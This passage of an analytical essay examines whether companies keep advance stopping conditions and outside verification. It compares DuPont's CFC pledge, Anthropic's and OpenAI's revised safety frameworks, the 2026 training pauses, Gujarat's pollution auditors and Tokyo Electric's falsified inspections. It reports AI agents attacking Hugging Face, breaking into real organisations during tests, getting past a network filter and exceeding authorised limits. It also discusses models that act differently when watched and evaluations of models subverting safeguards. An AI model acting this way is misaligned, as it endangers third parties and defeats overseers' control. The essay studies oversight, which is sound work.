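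The argument works only if the public knows that a score exists. Withdrawing DeNoble's paper in 1983 did Philip Morris no harm because so few people had heard of it. A rule on redactions must therefore also cover whole reports that a company blocks, and it works best if evaluators announce each study before starting it, as drug companies now register trials. The rule still would not catch an evaluator who softens a conclusion in the hope of being invited back, since there would be no deletion to disclose.

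A company can still give a regulator details that really are too dangerous or valuable to publish. In early 1973, the vinyl chloride producers could have asked the Europeans for consent to brief NIOSH in confidence. According to Lloyd's letter, the findings reached the agency on those terms in January 1974, after the deaths in Kentucky.

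## Stopping conditions stated in advance

Even when researchers are free to publish an adverse result, the company that makes the product can go on selling it. A stopping condition is meant to prevent that, and a complete one settles five things:

- the trigger, meaning the finding or event itself;
- the judge, meaning whoever decides that the trigger has occurred;
- what stops;
- how long it stops, and what must be true before it restarts;
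- any escape clause, such as an exception for a rival's conduct.

Suppose a chemical plant promises its neighbours to shut a production line if benzene at its fence exceeds 5 parts per billion in two weekly samples in a row. The county laboratory takes the samples. The line stays shut until four consecutive samples fall below the limit, and the only exception is a written order from the state governor. Anyone who can see the laboratory's figures can tell whether the company kept its word. If the company had promised to "act responsibly" on learning that its emissions were harmful, nobody could show a breach, because the company would decide what it had learned, what counted as harm and what responsibility required.

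One weak part can make a whole stopping condition ineffective. A plant that takes its own samples can take them on windy days, and one that doesn't say how long it will stop can shut the line for just an afternoon. But a precise condition can miss other hazards, because a benzene limit, for example, does nothing about a chlorine leak. A sincere firm that doesn't yet understand its hazard may therefore have good reason to leave some room for judgement, though that room also helps a firm that wants to delay.

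### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible scientific data showed that people could not use them without a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975 but changed the standard to "reputable evidence".

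DuPont's promise was better than the one the cigarette companies had made in 1954, because DuPont named a product and said it would stop making it. DuPont did not say who would judge the evidence, how much harm would be enough or how quickly production would end.

Estimates of ozone loss rose and then fell. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC releases would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, though it advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The Academy raised its estimate to about 16% in 1979, then cut it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, so DuPont could honestly say that year that the science had become less alarming.

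In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. Scientists argued over the cause until September 1987, when research aircraft found that ozone over Antarctica fell sharply where a chlorine compound rose. That month, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

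In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts and that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. On 15 March a NASA-organised international panel reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, after allowing for natural causes. On 24 March DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

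Heckert's refusal shows how little the word "credible" committed DuPont to. He asked for a measured loss that scientists could attribute to CFCs, a much stricter standard than reputable evidence of a health hazard. Nobody could prove that he had misapplied the pledge, because DuPont had never defined its terms. If DuPont had promised to stop once the Academy predicted a loss above 5%, the condition would have been met in 1976 and 1979 but not in 1984. DuPont might then have closed the business because of an estimate that scientists later halved, though closing it would still have been right given what scientists found in Antarctica.

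DuPont may have changed its mind because it had meant what it said and the panel's report convinced it. It acted within nine days and went further than the treaty, which required only a 50% cut. The other explanation is that stopping had become cheaper. DuPont had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when it thought customers were unlikely to pay more for them without a law. The treaty changed that by limiting CFCs for every large producer. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont had come to favour regulation partly because it expected to profit from the more expensive replacements.

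Both explanations are probably true in part. The panel's report explains the timing, and the treaty and the substitutes explain why DuPont could accept the report's findings. DuPont promised an orderly phase-out as substitutes became available, and it was still making CFCs in the 1990s. That plan was reasonable because hospitals and food stores needed refrigeration, but DuPont had not attached those conditions in 1975. The announcement is weak evidence that DuPont would have stopped on its own.

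### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic went much further than DuPont in spelling out its conditions. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model reached a stated capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place or pause. The policy defined the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank.

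Anthropic then revised the policy repeatedly, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists most of the changes. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified beforehand and instead required staff to make a case that a model was safely below each threshold. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. It also allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

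A further change, effective 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the third level's security had to withstand. Anthropic first used that level's safeguards the same month. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main route to the harms in question. That may be right, but a firm should expect outsiders to notice when it relaxes a requirement in the month the requirement first applies.

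Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) was still fairly strict in one respect, in requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied this rule at least once, in 2025, when it adopted the third level's safeguards without being certain that its models needed them. The safeguards included filters that block answers about biological weapons, and the company later said that their cost had been reasonable. Nobody found out whether it would have accepted a long pause on the same terms.

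The escape clause became broader over the same period. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes both versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Under the second version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

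The 2023 exception might never have applied, but the 2024 one could apply in any close race, because it needed only one careless competitor, and judging whether a competitor is "on track" to pass a threshold requires a forecast. As in the invented example of the binding rule, even a firm that is trying to delay has reason to sign a promise if the exception is easy to use.

### What replaced the pause

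On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, and it split the old requirements into plans it would follow regardless of what others did and recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against theft by hostile states, for instance, became a recommendation. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps this structure.

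| Part | First version, 2023 | Second version, 2024–25 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability that needs stricter safeguards than Anthropic has | The same, with the company having to show that a model falls short of the threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace Anthropic's researchers, and a condition about rivals also holds |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with board approval in some cases |
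| What stops | Training and release | Training and release, with interim measures allowed for some missing safeguards | Development and release, "as needed" |
| How long | Until the safeguards are ready | Until the safeguards are ready | Until the safety case is strong, Anthropic loses its lead, or it matches its rivals |
| Rivals' conduct | Excuses the company in an extreme emergency | Excuses it if a rival is close to a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Decides whether the promise applies at all |

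The last row matters most. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model as capable as its own. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety, which Anthropic must then match. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation the company says it is worried about. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

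Some other promises have become firmer. Anthropic says it will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses its models and explains why it is going ahead. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report. Staff can report breaches anonymously.

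Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments and on which it grades itself. One goal was to find ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Goals like these can lead to useful work, but missing one does not stop anything.

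### The argument against pausing alone

DuPont gave up CFCs after a treaty had bound its competitors, and Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 started from a similar difficulty. It can be set out as five steps, the first three of them stated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

1. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do together.
2. If one of them paused, others with weaker safeguards might carry on.
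3. The careless developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.
4. That loss would do more harm than the paused models would have done.
5. So a promise to pause regardless of what others do could leave the world less safe.

Few people dispute that the danger is shared. The claim that others would carry on is also plausible, and Anthropic (2026) supported it by noting that governments had acted slowly and that US policy had turned towards competition and growth. The company added that some safeguards it had once envisaged were beyond any single firm, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A firm that promised to wait for such security could wait a very long time.

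The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also the least certain. Suppose a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and its rivals' models add 3. If the careful company pauses, its 1 point disappears, so the world is worse off only if the pause pushes the rivals' share above 4. That might happen if customers and researchers moved to the rivals and the careful company stopped publishing safety methods that others copy. The rivals' share might also fall because, as Williams and Freund argue, a leading developer that halted at real sacrifice would give legislators a strong reason to take the danger seriously. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

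Any developer can also make this argument. Each tends to think itself more careful than the others, so each can conclude that its own pause would leave the field to worse people. If all of them accept the argument, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer a general halt. This does not refute Anthropic, which says the remedy is for third parties or governments to bind every developer. But the public cannot use the argument to tell which companies are sincere, since it would also suit a firm that wanted to delay.

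Amodei said in November that US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could probably halt for a few weeks, but not a year, without losing its place at the front. Anthropic could therefore have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, rather than indefinitely, and to explain itself at the end.

The company also argues that its policy could give the public a false picture of the danger. When the evidence is unclear and crossing a threshold would force a costly halt, the people who judge whether it has been crossed have a reason to say that it is still some way off. The company's thresholds turned out to be vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models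 were available before the results came in.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence that stopping conditions stated in advance can be hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Despite its decision, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

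The worry about honesty is sound, but it counts against letting the company judge whether it has crossed the threshold at least as much as it counts against the halt. If the county laboratory takes the samples, the chemical plant's hope for a low reading doesn't affect the result. AI has no equivalent of that laboratory yet, and an outside judge would need the access that external verification depends on. Anthropic could also have kept the halt and the rule that doubt counts as a crossing. That rule makes it harder for a company to convince itself that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

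### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Nine months later it withdrew that commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among conduct he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation. Calvin charged that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying the release of the Mythos model, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

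Those choices cost money and count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't address the complaint that people relied on a particular promise. Researchers may have joined the company because of it, and legislators may have thought a law less urgent. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and didn't correct it, even though the escape clause had always made the pause conditional.

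On the evidence, it is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than that it broke it. Its defenders can say that it never reached the point at which the promise applied. It announced the change before it got to the higher levels, published its reasons, and had always called the policy a living document. But the difference is small for anyone deciding how far to rely on such promises, because a company that can rewrite its stopping condition before the condition applies has told the public little more than how it expects to behave.

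Williams and Freund have a mixed view of Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. They first reacted rather negatively because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would follow, since 11 had adopted similar frameworks. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, and preferred honesty about limits to a promise it would not keep.

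The critics objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and said it could have promised minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before releasing its most capable models. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should lobby harder for a collective solution. Amodei later went some way towards this in a November essay, which proposed a law letting regulators block both the release and the internal training of models whose risks they judged unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

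### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's remaining promises about delay depend on one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company has redefined it several times. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. It said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

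The July revision took effect a week before the date covered by Anthropic's next Risk Report. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by that date. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said acceleration had been less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

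On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one a trend. It makes sense to let forecasts trigger a safeguard, since the research behind a trend is already done by the time the trend appears in test scores. But outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

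The admission fits Anthropic's claim that companies are more candid when candour does not force them to halt. Legal risk may also have contributed, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Either way, it doesn't look like something a firm would do if it had moved its threshold in July to avoid crossing it.

The admission set off a list of work: ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, better internal attacks on the company's own safeguards, and reports that outsiders review. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic would have needed that security before it trained or released a model past the threshold, unless it used its escape clause. The definitions have since changed, so the comparison is rough, but the requirement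 is now a recommendation. Anthropic was also considering revising the policy further to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

Amodei left one stopping promise that doesn't depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The only trigger is a change in the company's own judgement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know when that point had been reached. Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 is a fair example of what can happen to such a promise when the evidence is arguable.

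### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival's release, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This trigger is narrower than Anthropic's was in 2024 because it depends on a public release rather than on whether a rival is "on track" to reach a threshold. The required announcement would also leave a record that critics could use.

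OpenAI still decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the added risk is meaningful. Being more protective than the rival also offers limited protection if the rival is very careless. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, a company at 80 could drop to 21 after a competitor released a system at 20, and still be the more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk should prevent so large a fall, but outsiders would find that requirement the hardest to check.

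Both companies' clauses are based on the idea that safeguards do less good when others lack them. OpenAI's 2026 policy started from a requirement and reserved the right to lower it, as Anthropic's had before February. Anthropic now starts with a weaker commitment and promises to do more if its rivals do.

### The stops of 2026

Both companies halted work several times in the second half of 2026. The first case followed a written rule most closely. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The 2025 framework had named that level in advance and required safeguards during development once a model reached it. It also required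 OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified the safeguards for that level.

To its credit, OpenAI responded to doubt as well as to proof. But it finalized the controls at about the time it had to meet them. On 1 September it declared that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. The rule caused a pause, but the company decided how long it lasted and when the safeguards were good enough.

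No rule stated in advance required the other pauses. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

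On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

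Anthropic's largest stop came in November. Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

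| Stop | What came before it | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: internal work on GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber ability | Largely, though OpenAI judged the safeguards and the length |
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning, and its largest run | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic, August: outside cyber tests, riskier training | Models' break-ins during tests | No |
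| OpenAI, September: training and tool use of top models | Agent's escape past a network filter | No |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether it kept within its limits | No published pass mark |
| Anthropic, November: training of the next model | A higher standard the company had just set | No |

The frameworks missed most of these cases because their thresholds covered only model capabilities. The problems in 2026 came from agents' behavior during tests and training, and from how weakly the companies had contained them. For example, neither company had promised to respond to an agent breaking into a real system by stopping all similar tests until someone independent had reviewed the cause. Either company could make that promise now, with experience of what such a stop involves.

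An unplanned stop can still be good evidence of sincerity if the company had little to lose by carrying on. After the Hugging Face attack, even a firm that was using its safety commitments to stall would have had strong reasons to pause, because the press and the Senate were paying attention. The shelved release and Anthropic's November delay are more informative because neither company was responding to a public disaster. Amodei said that the delay did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, and he called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. A firm that cared only about keeping up would have been less likely to choose that delay.

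Halts made without a published condition are a much weaker reason to rely on a company next time than a written condition, because the public hears only about the halts that happen. If a company saw ten alarming test results in a year, stopped for two and announced both, it would look careful, and nobody outside would know about the other eight. If it had published the trigger beforehand, people who learned that the trigger had occurred could ask why the company didn't stop.

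One of Anthropic's November measures does have the form of a stated condition. After training a new model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, as a precaution against AI systems improving their successors faster than people can follow. The trigger needs little interpretation and the waiting period is fixed. However, only Anthropic knows when it finished training a model and when its researchers began using it.

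## External verification

In external verification, an outside checker compares a claim of compliance, such as "we waited 14 days before using the model", with logs, measurements or staff accounts. Anthropic promised an exact wait of 14 days, but outsiders have to ask the company whether it kept that promise.

Researching a hazard is a different job from verifying a company's claims about it. A toxicologist might study whether 5 parts per billion of benzene harms a plant's neighbours, while an inspector checks whether the plant shut its line when the reading went above 5. A plant can pass every inspection against a limit that is far too loose, and it can break a commitment about a hazard that turns out to be trivial. In AI the same organisations do both jobs, which makes the two easy to confuse. METR studies a hazard when it tests whether a model can work alone for a day. It verifies a claim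 when it reads Anthropic's internal figures to see whether the company applied its own threshold correctly.

### What a checker needs

An auditor needs access to the places where a breach would show and must choose where to look. Suppose a company holds 200 test records and 10 of them reveal a breach. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the 10, but the chance may be zero if the company picks the 20.

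Examining only the finished AI model often misses important risks. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models can also sometimes tell that someone is testing them, and may then behave differently.

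The checker must also be competent and have enough time. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

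The auditor's income must not depend on a favorable report. Anthropic accepted this principle in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Somebody also has to check the auditor, who can be lazy or corrupt even when the client doesn't control the fee.

These last two requirements reinforce each other. Suppose a factory pays an auditor 50 a year and will hire someone else after a bad report. If a second team repeats one audit in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed 250 to make lying unprofitable. If a regulator assigns the clients, the auditor loses nothing by telling the truth, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

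### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested this reasoning on real auditors. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator from 2009. They took 473 factories and put 233 of them, chosen by lot, under new rules:

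- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, and nothing from the factory.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but independent technicians who took their own readings found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass.

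Under the new rules, factories did not choose or pay their auditors, and auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory complied. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones. The false reports came more from the old arrangement than from any shortage of honest or capable auditors.

Factories under the new rules had also cut their pollution by the end of the experiment, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear now that the regulator had accurate readings.

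The same factories got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The factories were also subject to a law and a regulator that could close them. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no such threat, in which case accurate audits would inform the public but might not change what the company does. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

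### Tokyo Electric Power's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power, which ran 17 reactors at three sites in Japan, hid damage for more than a decade despite having skilled outside inspectors and a government regulator. Besides the inspections the law required, the company did its own checks of parts such as the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. It hired contractors for much of this work and kept the records itself.

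In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for one of those contractors, General Electric, found a cracked steam dryer in the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. By his account, the utility had the inspectors remove the cracks from the video record. He wrote to the Japanese government in 2000, after General Electric dismissed him.

*Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (Onishi and Belson, *New York Times*, 2011) reports that the regulator revealed Sugaoka's identity to Tokyo Electric and told the company to inspect its own reactors, which kept running for two more years. The inquiry progressed once General Electric began to cooperate and supplied its own records of the work.

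On 29 August 2002 the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of false records at Tokyo Electric, involving 13 reactors and going back to the late 1980s. Several concerned cracks in core shrouds. The company's chairman and president resigned. That autumn investigators also learned that staff had pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel in 1991 and 1992 to hide a leak during a test the government required. By April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection. In 2007 it admitted about 200 further falsifications between 1977 and 2002.

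The contractor's inspectors had access and could recognize cracks, but Tokyo Electric was their employer's customer. The regulator should have provided a second check, but it passed the complaint back to Tokyo Electric. The truth came out because one inspector no longer had a job to lose, and because the contractor kept its own records, which the utility could not edit.

Tokyo Electric's engineers may have believed that the cracks were harmless. Japanese rules at the time had no standard for how much cracking a working reactor could safely have, so reporting even a minor crack could mean a long and costly repair. Japan later changed the rules to include such a standard. People who must obey a limit they find unreasonable have a motive to falsify records, which is a fair argument for setting limits carefully. It also makes outside checks more necessary, because the same people record whether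 they met the limit.

### Inside the AI companies before September 2026

Outside testing of AI models mostly happened just before release until February 2026, when METR began a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from each company's internal use of AI. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

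METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals that do not depend on product launches, so a company cannot limit the evaluators to the last few days before a release. The exercise also covers four companies in the same weeks, so people would notice if one dropped out next time.

The companies decided how much to tell METR about their own practices. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. A company could therefore withhold facts that readers would need to judge METR's conclusions, though it could not write those conclusions itself. The exercise depended on the companies' cooperation, which METR might not have got on stricter terms.

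OpenAI gave evaluators more access that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

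According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators, METR and Redwood, agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

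### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside a company for a period to verify its conduct. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also do this and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. They could also verify that Anthropic "is keeping its safety commitments", which is verification in the strict sense. Neither company had previously promised to let outsiders do this so broadly.

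Accenture was a curious choice of first partner, because the consulting firm helps businesses and governments adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. The money could help with a shortage of qualified people, but a firm that invests alongside Anthropic falls some way short of the independence that Anthropic itself describes.

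Negotiations over what outside evaluators could publish were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

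Thirty-three days after the pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

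METR is an exception, however. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third | About what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that whether an evaluator moves up a tier depends on the company it is evaluating.

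METR has since used its right to discuss redactions by telling readers of its October assessment how much of the evidence Anthropic had removed. Those readers still couldn't check METR's reasoning, but unlike readers of the July pilot's summary, they knew how much they were taking on trust.

Anthropic's leaders compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But bank examiners are public officials with a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew its access. Critics in the same article instead compare the arrangement to accounting, where firms have audited clients they could not risk offending, and think only state regulation would be enough.

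### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, by testing four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
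2. Strong tests do not bring such behaviour out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it can sample the model at intermediate stages of training and read the monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

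Starting in early December, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's tests of a model's alignment after training are good enough to catch faults such as deception. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. They will use their own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz reasonably thought this looked much like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer by finding faults for the company to fix, but the public will learn little from this about whether OpenAI kept its word.

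The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each, three weeks | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
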